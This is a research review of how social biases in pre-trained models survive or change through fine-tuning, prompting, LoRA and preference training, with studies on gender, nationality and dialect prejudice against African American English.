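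The strong hypothesis predicts that β₁, the coefficient for the base model's bias, is larger than β₂, the coefficient for the fine-tuning data. In both tasks, β₂ was larger. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio, while a reduction in the base model's bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%. The base model mattered more in the comment task, where a one-standard-deviation increase in its negativity towards a group went with 3.7% more false alarms. A 10% increase in the share of toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data went with 6.3% more. These figures may understate the base model's influence, because a few template sentences measure its bias imprecisely, which tends to pull its coefficient towards zero.

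Simple changes to the fine-tuning data did not reduce the bias, although changing the data should reduce it if they explain most of it. After the researchers balanced "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the classifier's biases still correlated at 0.94 with its original biases.

In the comment task, Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data. The classifier built on the pre-trained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93. The classifier without pre-training lost the pattern, with a correlation of 0.09 that could be due to chance. They suspect that RoBERTa had already learned from insults on the web to associate words such as "gay" with toxicity. The base model's bias therefore mattered most when the fine-tuning data did not mention the group.

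*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) used the same design with BERT, a similar model, and again found that the fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than the base model did. Balancing the biographies failed again, but deleting 75 common words that BERT represented as similar to "he" or "she" reduced the pre-trained model's bias for every occupation. This suggests that balancing failed because biographies of men and women differ in more than their pronouns.

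### How much data it takes to displace a bias

Neither of these studies tested how many fine-tuning examples are needed to displace a base model's bias. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) tested this for image classifiers in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pre-trained one network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, which gave it a strong tendency to rely on gender. For comparison, they pre-trained three other networks, one each for recognising hats, fringes and chubby faces.

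They then fine-tuned all four networks to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images for each. They measured bias as the difference between how often the classifier wrongly detected an attribute in women and in men. The network pre-trained on gender was more biased than every comparison network for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven.

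Pre-training bias was more likely to survive when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning images, or when it was harder to learn than gender. In both cases, relying on gender helps the network with its new task. The choice of pre-trained network stopped affecting the bias once there were enough fine-tuning images, about 512 for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

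The mix of fine-tuning images had a large effect too. In one test, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned a pre-trained network called MoCo on 1,024 images. They varied the share of women among the people with bags under their eyes in those images, but kept it at 20% in the test images.

| Share of women among fine-tuning images with the attribute | Excess false positives for men | Accuracy score (AUC) |
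|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 0.88 |
| 30% | 27 points | 0.88 |
| 40% | 5 points | 0.85 |

AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it. Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths with almost no loss of accuracy. Making the same change by reweighting existing images instead of adding new ones cut the gap by about a quarter, from 45 points to 34.

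A small change in the fine-tuning data also helped with groups that were rare in pre-training. One network was pre-trained mostly on photographs from richer countries and then fine-tuned on 128 images. When 10% of those images were diverse, it recognised 8.4% of household objects in a geographically diverse test. With 20%, it recognised 21.7%, more than the 13.1% recognised by a network pre-trained on diverse photographs and fine-tuned with the original 10%.

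These are the most encouraging results for a developer who cannot change the base model. But to use this remedy, the developer needs to know which bias to correct and have images labelled by group. Wang and Russakovsky tested only one network design and retrained all of its weights. They expected other forms of bias, such as stereotyped depictions, to transfer differently.

### Adaptation by prompts alone

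Many organisations adapt a language model without further training, by writing instructions and perhaps a few examples into the prompt. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether bias persists when models are adapted this way, using four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

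The test used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In a sentence such as "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because she was late," the model has to identify who was late. The grammar allows either answer in half of the sentences.

The researchers first compared the probabilities each model gave to the two occupations as continuations of the text. They then posed the same choice as a multiple-choice question, with either no examples or three. They scored both tests by selection bias, the difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female. If a model picked "receptionist" in 70% of the sentences with "she" and 30% of those with "he", the score would be 40 points.

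Across 40 occupations, the scores before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.92 or higher when the prompt told the model to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. It was at least 0.97 in the one model tested with 3 to 30 examples in the prompt, whether or not the examples were stereotyped.

A high correlation means that the occupations stayed in roughly the same order, but the bias can still shrink. In the largest Llama model, the average selection bias fell from 22 points to 10 with the multiple-choice format, while the correlation was still 0.94.

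The models that Mackraz and colleagues called pre-trained had already been through post-training. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by most of the same team, corrected this by adding the base models of Mistral and Falcon. Prompting these base models gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. Their biases also correlated at 0.98 or higher with those of the post-trained versions, in line with the studies that followed OLMo through its training.

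The follow-up also used a set of questions about other groups, and the results varied more. The lowest correlations were 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but only 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. A strong result for gender therefore may not hold for other groups.

These high correlations are less surprising than they look, because prompting leaves every weight unchanged. The studies tested the same model on the same material in two formats, and Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no causal claim. Prompts can still change a model's behaviour, however. When the prompt contained statements that reversed the usual stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, the correlation fell to −0.62 in the smaller Llama model but was still 0.87 in Falcon.

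### Fine-tuned models that write text

To compare generators with classifiers fairly, a study has to fine-tune the generator. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models, BART and PEGASUS, to summarise news articles. They took Wikipedia biographies of people from 15 countries, replaced each person's name with one from another country, and left everything else unchanged, including the stated nationality. When they renamed a French sprinter Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

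BART gave the nationality suggested by the name, instead of the one in the text, in 27% of summaries with Asian names, 13% with European names and 3% with names from the Americas. The base model's bias was measured by how often it completed sentences such as "[Name] is a citizen of ___" with the country associated with the name. Across the 15 nationalities, this measure correlated with the summariser's error rate at about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS.

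The link also held when the fine-tuning data changed. When Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART on two cleaner collections of news summaries, it made fewer errors, but the correlations were 0.91 and 0.94. So the fine-tuning data affected how often errors occurred, while their distribution across nationalities still followed the base model. This evidence is correlational, and some names are easier to identify with a single country, which could raise both measures.

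Other models that generate text show no clear transfer. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and often serves as the visual part of a larger system. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and linked each one to the same language model through a small connector that converts CLIP's output into input the language model can use. They trained only the connector, using the same captions and questions about images each time.

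They then calculated 28 correlations between bias in the CLIP models and bias in the finished systems, using several measures of bias for gender, skin tone and ethnicity. None was statistically significant. The strongest, 0.61, compared two different attributes, ethnicity before adaptation and skin tone afterwards.

With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study cannot rule out a moderate link. It is good evidence against a strong and consistent link between these particular measures, but it does not show that no bias transfers.

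### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the correlations compare.

| Study | Adaptation | Correlation calculated across | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | Fine-tuned text classifiers | Occupations or identity terms | 0.43 and 0.59 |
| Ladhak and colleagues | Fine-tuned summarisers | Nationalities | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Mackraz and colleagues | Prompts only | Occupations | 0.94 or higher |
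| Ramos and colleagues | Trained connector between frozen models | Ten CLIP models | 0.61 at most, not significant |

The studies of classifiers, summarisers and prompts tested whether the groups most affected by a model's bias before adaptation were still the most affected afterwards. Ramos and colleagues tested whether the most biased of ten models before adaptation was still the most biased afterwards. These tests can give different results. For example, if all ten models linked nurses with women and mechanics with men about equally strongly, each could keep that pattern through adaptation while small random changes reshuffled their ranking.

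Fine-tuning data may outweigh pre-training bias more easily in a classifier than in a generator. A classifier has a few labels to choose from, and fine-tuning directly teaches it when to use each one. A summariser can write almost anything, which leaves more room for associations from pre-training to affect the output. Ladhak and colleagues' results fit this explanation. PEGASUS, which mostly copied phrases from the article, made far fewer nationality errors than BART, which rephrased more. But none of these studies fine-tuned the same base model on comparable data as both a classifier and a generator. The CLIP systems also wrote text and showed no clear transfer, so the distinction cannot explain all the results.

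**The size and balance of the fine-tuning data** is the explanation with the best experimental support, but only for image classifiers. Wang and Russakovsky varied the number and mix of images directly, and each change altered the bias. Steed and colleagues found that simple rebalancing failed for text, even with a very large dataset. For generators, the closest evidence comes from swapping whole datasets, which Ladhak and colleagues did, as did the cross-tuning experiment on cognitive biases. In both cases, the base model continued to shape the pattern of bias.

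**One factor is whether the fine-tuning data mention the group.** When Steed and colleagues removed the comments about identity groups, only the pre-trained classifier kept its bias. This factor may also help explain the summarisers' bias, because news summaries do little to weaken a model's link between a Japanese name and Japan. By the same reasoning, a hospital's notes could correct a model's associations about sex, which they record for every patient, but leave those about religion unchanged if they seldom mention it. No study here has tested that prediction in a generative model.

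Evidence is mixed on whether a model keeps more of its original bias when fine-tuning changes fewer of its weights. Salman and colleagues froze some layers and found that bias persisted even when the new data did not contain it. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the freezing explains this result. In summarisers, however, changing fewer weights went with less bias. Ladhak and colleagues found that the overall rate of nationality errors in BART fell from 12.9% with full fine-tuning to 6.7% when they trained only small added layers, and to 4.6% when they trained only the last layer. The last-layer version also copied more from the article, which could explain its lower rate, but the version with added layers copied slightly less than the fully fine-tuned one. Asian names still produced the most errors in every version.

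*Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2024) measured political bias by checking whether summaries of tweets gave left-leaning and right-leaning opinions the same shares as the tweets did. Fine-tuning increased the bias, but by less when it changed fewer weights, although the range of topics in the training data then mattered more. Freezing weights can evidently preserve a bias from pre-training or limit one that fine-tuning adds, so the number of trainable weights alone does not predict the outcome.

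Ramos and colleagues propose that a frozen language model can even erase differences between the models connected to it, because each connector has to produce numbers that the same language model can use. The average similarity between their ten systems' representations of images rose from 0.940 to 0.994, but they did not repeat the experiment with an unfrozen language model, so they have not tested whether freezing caused the rise.

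Mackraz and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have missed bias transfer because they used different bias scores before and after adaptation. Their own studies used one score throughout but also replaced fine-tuning with prompting, so it is unclear which change produced the higher correlations. Two results suggest that the choice of score is not the whole explanation. Steed and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same kind of score before and after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data still accounted for almost all of the link between bias before and after fine-tuning. Ladhak and colleagues found a strong link despite using different scores, probably because both scores measured the same association between names and countries.

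The choice of test material can affect measured bias as much as the formula does. When Ramos and colleagues ranked 29 CLIP models by gender bias, the fourth least biased model on the full set of images was the most biased on images containing guitars. A weak correlation between two tests that use different images or sentences may therefore be due as much to the material as to any effect of fine-tuning.

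## Why can training after pre-training leave a bias in place?

Training after pre-training changes a model only where the new examples or rewards push it to change, so an association learned in pre-training can survive if the later training never tests it. This can be shown algebraically for a very simple model, and experiments on image classifiers mostly support it. In language models, the best-studied case is prejudice against speakers of African American English. Training on human preferences seems to have made some models describe Black people much more favourably, with little effect on how they judge people who write in that dialect.

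### A weight that fine-tuning cannot reach

The algebra comes from Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They begin with a classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With two features, this is:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training compares p with the correct label y, which is 1 or 0, and adjusts each weight by a small step:

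change in wⱼ = −η × (p − y) × xⱼ

Here η is the learning rate, which scales each step. The step is also multiplied by xⱼ, so a weight does not change when its feature is zero, however wrong the prediction is.

Suppose a pre-trained model predicts whether a patient has a disease, and its weights are (2, 3). The first feature is a test result, +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The second is a demographic cue, 1 if the patient's record contains it and 0 if not. A hospital fine-tunes the model on records that never contain the cue. In these records, 80% of patients with a positive test have the disease, and 20% of those with a negative test. Training lowers the first weight from 2 to about 1.39, which reproduces those percentages exactly. The second weight is still 3, so the fine-tuned model gives these probabilities of disease:

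| Test result | Record without the cue | Record with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% | 99% |
| Negative | 20% | 83% |

The hospital would not detect the bias from pre-training by testing the model on more of its own records. The bias would appear only when a patient with the cue arrived.

The same holds with many features. Each update is a multiple of some training input, so the total change is a sum of multiples of the fine-tuning inputs. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the weights unchanged in any direction perpendicular to all of those inputs, and such a direction always exists when there are fewer examples than features. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but in a short fine-tuning run this usually has little effect on an unused weight.

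The result changes if the cue varies independently of both the test result and the disease. Suppose half of the hospital's patients have the cue and half have a positive test. The original model gives patients with the cue an average probability of 86%, although only half of them are ill. For these patients, p − y is positive on average and x₂ is 1, so the updates push the second weight down. With enough training, this weight reaches zero and the two columns of the table become the same.

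Fine-tuning only partly corrects the weight on a cue that appears in every training record. Most classifiers have a constant term, and if x₂ is always 1, the constant and the second weight receive identical updates. If they started at 0 and 3, they would end at −1.5 and 1.5. The predictions would then be right for patients with the cue, but half of the old difference between them and patients without it would remain.

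### Planted triggers, dogs and faces

Real networks have many layers, and retraining can change the features as well as the weights on them. To find out how far the argument still applies, Salman and colleagues planted a bias in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by adding a small yellow square to some of the pictures of dogs. They trained a network on this collection and then fine-tuned it on other collections without the square. They then counted how often adding the square to a test image turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

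Retraining only the last layer is closest to the linear case, because all the features stay fixed. Networks exposed to the square in pre-training remained more sensitive to it on every new task. Retraining every layer weakened the effect but did not remove it. When every layer was retrained, the other network designs tested were all less sensitive to the square than the main one.

Adding the square to more dog pictures in the pre-training data made the pre-trained network more sensitive to it but did not consistently make the fine-tuned network more sensitive. A rare association in the pre-training data can therefore transfer, and its strength before fine-tuning may not reliably predict its strength after.

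The researchers then tried to remove the bias by adding the square to fine-tuning images of every class equally often, so that it could not help tell the classes apart. This removed the bias when they retrained every layer, as the linear argument suggests, but some of it remained when they retrained only the last layer. One likely reason is that the frozen layers had already mixed the square with features of dogs, so the last layer could not discard the square without also losing those features.

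Two further experiments used more natural cues. In the first, the researchers pre-trained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs where people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 new pictures of each animal, all without people. A person in the picture still made the network more likely to answer "dog", whether the researchers had retrained one layer or all of them.

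In the second experiment, the pre-training set had 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, but 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. A network trained to recognise old faces could therefore use gender as a shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 other faces in which gender gave no information about age, using three mixes of men and women. With every mix, the network remained more likely to classify men as old than a network pre-trained on balanced data.

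| Cue learned in pre-training | Fine-tuning data | Last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Bias remained | Bias remained but was weaker |
| Yellow square | Squares spread evenly over classes | Some bias remained | Bias removed |
| People with dogs | No people | Bias remained | Bias remained |
| Gender with age | Women only, half old and half young | Bias remained | Bias remained |
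| Gender with age | Men and women, each half old and half young | Bias remained | Bias remained |

The algebra explains most of these results. The set with no people resembles the records without the cue, and the women-only set resembles the records in which every patient has the cue. But the algebra does not explain why retraining every layer on balanced faces failed to remove the gender bias. Gender affects many parts of a face, including some that also show age, so it is probably harder to separate from the task than a yellow square is. Training may also have stopped before the correction was complete.

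Salman and colleagues' result on faces also seems to conflict with Wang and Russakovsky's finding that the choice of pre-trained network stopped mattering after at most about 4,096 fine-tuning images, since Salman and colleagues used more than twice as many. But their network learned the same task in pre-training and fine-tuning, so it began fine-tuning with a shortcut that already worked fairly well, while Wang and Russakovsky's networks had to learn a new task.

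Salman and colleagues also found the effect without planting or exaggerating a bias. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and networks trained on it respond strongly to any chain-like pattern. The researchers fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures with no fence class, and then laid a chain pattern over the test pictures. The network's predictions shifted heavily towards one class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 showed no such shift, which is good evidence that the bias came from pre-training.

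All of these experiments used image classifiers, so applying their results to generative models is an inference. In a language model, the linear argument applies most directly to the list of numbers that represents each input word. If the word "Muslim" never appears in the fine-tuning text, training doesn't update that word's list through its use as input. But the later layers that process the list do change, which can accidentally strengthen or weaken the word's associations. Many models also use the same list to choose the next word, and in those models training adjusts it slightly even if the word never appears.

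### LoRA and small corrections

LoRA makes it easier to see what fine-tuning can leave alone, because it keeps the original weights and adds a correction to them:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is one of the base model's weight matrices, a grid of d × k numbers that converts a list of k numbers into a list of d numbers. B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. One of the two starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the base model (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*). If W₀ has 4,096 × 4,096 numbers and the rank is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, equal to 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W₀.

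For an input x, the matrix now produces W₀x + B(Ax). A reduces x to r numbers, and the correction B(Ax) depends only on those numbers. When the rank r is 16, the update adds no correction to that matrix's output for at least 4,080 of the 4,096 independent directions in which inputs can vary, so an association that lies in those directions stays unchanged.

A low-rank correction can still remove a bias. In the hospital example, adding (0, −3) to the original weights of (2, 3) would cancel the whole effect of the cue, and this correction has a rank of 1, the smallest possible. A rank-1 correction can also completely cancel a single association in a large matrix if training on the fine-tuning data changes the weights in that direction. Whether a bias survives therefore depends on the data as well as the rank.

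Tests of skills also give mixed results. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, then measured what it had forgotten with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming instructions, the model averaged 0.51 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.41 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics instructions, LoRA at rank 256 forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, scoring 0.57 against 0.56. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA also caused a substantial loss of earlier skills. Stereotypes may not behave like skills, but these results show that freezing the original weights does not protect everything the base model learned.

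Studies disagree on whether LoRA leaves more bias in place than full fine-tuning. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that LoRA could preserve biased and toxic behaviour from the base model, especially at low ranks, while full fine-tuning reduced it more consistently. The paper attributes this to how little LoRA changed the models' output. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on two image models and two language models. LoRA made some differences between groups worse, but in many cases it was as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer. A hospital therefore cannot assume that either method will leave less bias.

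### Why equal rewards preserve an unequal split

Preference training works differently from training on example answers. The developer gives each answer y a reward r(y), based on which answers people prefer, and trains the model to earn high rewards. Chasing rewards alone could make the model repeat a few high-scoring phrases, so the developer adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. Training then looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise:

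Σ p(y) × r(y) − β × Σ p(y) × log[p(y) / p_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved from the reference model and is zero if it has not moved. β sets the size of the penalty for this movement.

At the best possible p, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The benefit of extra probability must therefore be the same for every answer:

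r(y) − β × log[p(y) / p_ref(y)] − β = constant

Solving this for p(y) gives:

p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO, the method used for the OLMo models, aims for the same optimum without training a separate model to predict rewards.

Preference training thus multiplies the reference model's probabilities instead of replacing them. Suppose the reference model writes practice cases for medical students, and 65% of the patients are men. If a case earns the same reward whether the patient is a man or a woman, training multiplies both shares by the same number, and the split stays at 65:35 even if the raters have no prejudice.

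Even a small difference in reward would change the split. The shares would become equal if cases about women received an extra reward of β × log(65/35), or about 0.62β, which is about 0.06 when β is 0.1. The same advantage for cases about men would move the split from 65:35 to about 78:22.

Equal reward also requires more than raters who ignore gender. If the reference model writes more detailed cases about men and raters prefer detail, the share of cases about men will grow even though nobody rewarded that directly. The split is certain to stay the same only if cases about men and cases about women earn the same distribution of rewards.

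The formula may help explain a pattern in stories written by OLMo 3. Gadhia and colleagues found that the odds of a female character rose by a factor of about 1.2 between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while the most male-dominated occupations still had the fewest women. A small, equal reward for female characters in every occupation would have this effect, because it would multiply all the odds by the same factor and leave the occupations in the same order. Nobody has tested whether the rewards were equal across occupations.

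The rewards used in preference training may themselves be biased towards some dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites work by Mire and colleagues (2025) in which reward models, the systems that predict human preferences during training, favoured standard American English. Training with such a reward model would strengthen a language model's existing preference for standard American English.

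### Judging speakers by their dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. A speaker might say "I be so happy" to describe something that happens regularly, where a speaker of standard American English would say "I am so happy". The dialect can suggest a speaker's race without stating it, so researchers can use it to test whether post-training removes racial bias or only stops models from expressing it openly.

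Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise method, in which linguists play recordings of the same message in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English, and put them into prompts such as "a person who says ... tends to be". They then measured how probable the model found adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. The score for each adjective was:

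association = average of log[P(adjective | dialect tweet) / P(adjective | standard tweet)]

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more closely with African American English. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after the African American English version and 0.1% after the standard one, that pair would contribute log(2), or 0.69. The researchers also compared 2,000 tweets in each variety without matching meanings, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things. The results were broadly the same.

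The adjectives came from a series of surveys, begun in 1933, that asked American students about ethnic stereotypes, so the researchers could compare the models with people. They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They called stereotypes covert if dialect triggered them and overt if naming a racial group did.

The covert stereotypes were more negative than any the surveys recorded about African Americans, and they most resembled those of the 1930s. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most closely linked with the dialect were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". These three models were trained without human feedback, so feedback cannot be the source of their prejudice. GPT-4's overt and covert stereotypes were almost opposites. Its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the prompt named African Americans, but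 "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" for speakers of the dialect.

The researchers then asked the models to match speakers with 84 occupations. The models were less likely to link speakers of African American English than speakers of standard English with any job. The jobs they linked most closely with standard English, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree. Those they linked most closely with African American English included cook, soldier and guard, along with several in music and entertainment. Jobs with a stronger link to African American English had lower prestige on average, although the strength of the link explained only 19% of the differences in prestige.

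Two more tests described imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. In the first, the models had to convict or acquit a person accused of an unspecified crime. In the second, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death.

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
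| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The figures come from comparing the probabilities of single words, and no court would decide a case this way, so they cannot predict how much dialect would matter in a case file with real evidence. But because the tweets had no bearing on guilt, any consistent difference between dialects is a sign of prejudice.

Hofmann and colleagues found that each of the eight features of African American English they tested triggered the stereotypes by itself, and that texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly. They also tested whether unusual spelling or non-standard English in general could explain the results, using texts with random errors and texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English. Neither explained them fully.

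### Removed, hidden or left alone?

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, to GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated the five adjectives most closely linked with African Americans or with the dialect on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Type of stereotype | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
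|---|---|---|
| Overt | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first overt figure comes from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The published article omits the minus sign, but its statistical test fits the negative value better. Using the negative value, the gap between overt and covert stereotypes grew from about 0.9 to 2.1 points, entirely because of the change in overt stereotypes. The covert stereotypes became slightly less negative, which narrowed the gap, but that change was not statistically significant. Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice than smaller ones.

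Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback obscures racism on the surface. It may have left the dialect bias unchanged rather than hidden it. They point out that common human-feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat the two varieties equally. Dialect is like the cue that is always zero in the hospital's records, because training provides no signal to correct how the model uses it. Developers look for open racism, so they train against it. The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is imperfect because these commercial products may have differed in ways other than human feedback.

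Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Aligning to What?*. They applied three kinds of preference training to the base model Llama 3 8B, mostly with a dataset designed to make assistants helpful and harmless, and repeated the matched-guise test. None of the three changed the covert pattern much, while the overt associations changed more easily. DPO shifted trait scores towards African American English by an average of 0.18, but the shift was almost the same for every trait, so favourable and unfavourable traits kept their relative positions. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the shift smaller.

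The researchers also translated nearly 75,000 of the preference examples into African American English and trained on the translations. The associations shifted further towards the dialect, but the pattern across traits remained. This suggests that adding more of the dialect to the training data does not remove the bias if nothing in the examples contradicts the stereotype.

Barnhart and colleagues' results differ in some respects from Hofmann and colleagues'. Llama 3 covertly linked both very negative and very positive traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. Its overt stereotypes were negative, as were those of every other model they tested. Barnhart and colleagues also trained only with LoRA. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3 went through much more post-training. Its covert associations varied less with how positive or negative a trait was, but it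 linked most traits more closely with standard English. Heavier post-training can evidently change covert associations, but may not remove them.

In another test, post-training seemed to make a covert bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 70B. It tested explicit bias by asking whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" with, for example, a revolver, and implicit bias by asking the model to assign "black" and "white" to words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The share of biased answers to the explicit questions fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the assistant. On the implicit task, where 50% would indicate no bias, it rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

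Sun and colleagues looked inside smaller versions of the model and found that the assistant tended to represent "black" in the implicit task as a colour, while the base model represented it as both a colour and a race. They argue that post-training taught the model to avoid bias only when it recognises that the subject is race. When they copied activations from a prompt that was plainly about race into the implicit task, biased answers fell from 97% to 71%, which supports this explanation.

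But if the assistant takes "black" to mean a colour, some of its answers may reflect black's use as a symbol of evil or danger rather than a belief about Black people. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the rate was almost the same, at 93.6%. When the prompt instead used names typical of Black and white Americans, the rate fell to 38.5%, below the unbiased level. The rise from 64% to 91% is therefore weak evidence that post-training increased racial prejudice, but it shows that explicit questions can fail to reveal a large change in a model's associations.

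### Tests on newer models

Later studies found prejudice against African American English in newer models too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When they rated one tweet at a time, all three tended to give the African American English versions lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones. Most of the differences were small or moderate.

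The differences grew for most traits when the models rated both versions of a tweet side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the average difference, measured in standard deviations, increased by 52%. An employer that asks a model to rank applicants could therefore get more biased results than a test of single texts would suggest.

Telling the models which dialect a tweet was in had mixed effects when they rated one tweet at a time. When they rated tweets side by side, it increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. Kondapally and colleagues see this as evidence that post-training does not remove overt bias. However, their prompts named the dialect and included the tweet, whereas Hofmann and colleagues' overt test named a racial group and included no dialect text. A model could respond favourably to the words "African Americans" and still rate a text labelled as African American English unfavourably.

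The same study partly tests the linear argument on text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version, so that dialect no longer helped to predict the score. The gap between the two versions shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others, including intelligence when the model rated tweets separately. Such data would eventually remove the bias in the simple linear model, but they only partly removed it in a language model fine-tuned with LoRA on about 1,600 pairs.

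*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested a different behaviour in six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Given the first part of a tweet in African American English, all six tended to prefer a continuation in standard English. Standard English is far more common in training text, so this preference does not by itself show negative associations with the dialect's speakers. It could still change what people write when they use a model to finish or edit their text.

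*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about short texts. In one experiment, he wrote 35 texts in both dialects and compared how often the models answered yes to each version.

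| Question | Change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models showing a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |

The gaps for hireability and intelligence are clearer evidence of prejudice than the larger gaps for traits such as professionalism, because the texts had the same content. A model's judgment that a text is unprofessional may reflect how many employers would see it. Törnberg wrote the texts himself and used many features of the dialect in each, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary writing.

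In his other experiment, the texts differed only in the person's name. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3 points. A company that tested its hiring model only by changing names would find a small advantage for Black applicants and miss the 31-point penalty for dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have slightly overcorrected the bias that is easiest to detect. The results fit that explanation, but he tested no base models, so it remains unclear whether post-training caused the difference.

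## How can a model's output be more biased than its training data?

A model's output can be more biased than its training data because developers usually set the model to favour the most likely words or images, which turns a moderate preference into a strong one. In image generators, the depth of the network may also contribute to the amplification. However, some reported amplification is an artifact of comparing the output with training examples that did not resemble the prompts. In a study of gender and occupation in Stable Diffusion, using training examples that matched the prompts more closely reduced the measured amplification by about two thirds.

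### Which training data are comparable?

The amplification of a group's share is a difference:

amplification = group's share in the output − group's share in comparable training data

The measured amplification depends on which training images the output is compared with. Women made up 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images but only 10% of the engineers it generated, so the model seems to have amplified the bias by 15 percentage points. But among training images whose captions did not state a gender, women also made up only 10% of the engineers. These images are a closer match for a prompt like "an engineer", which does not state a gender either, and compared with them the amplification is zero.

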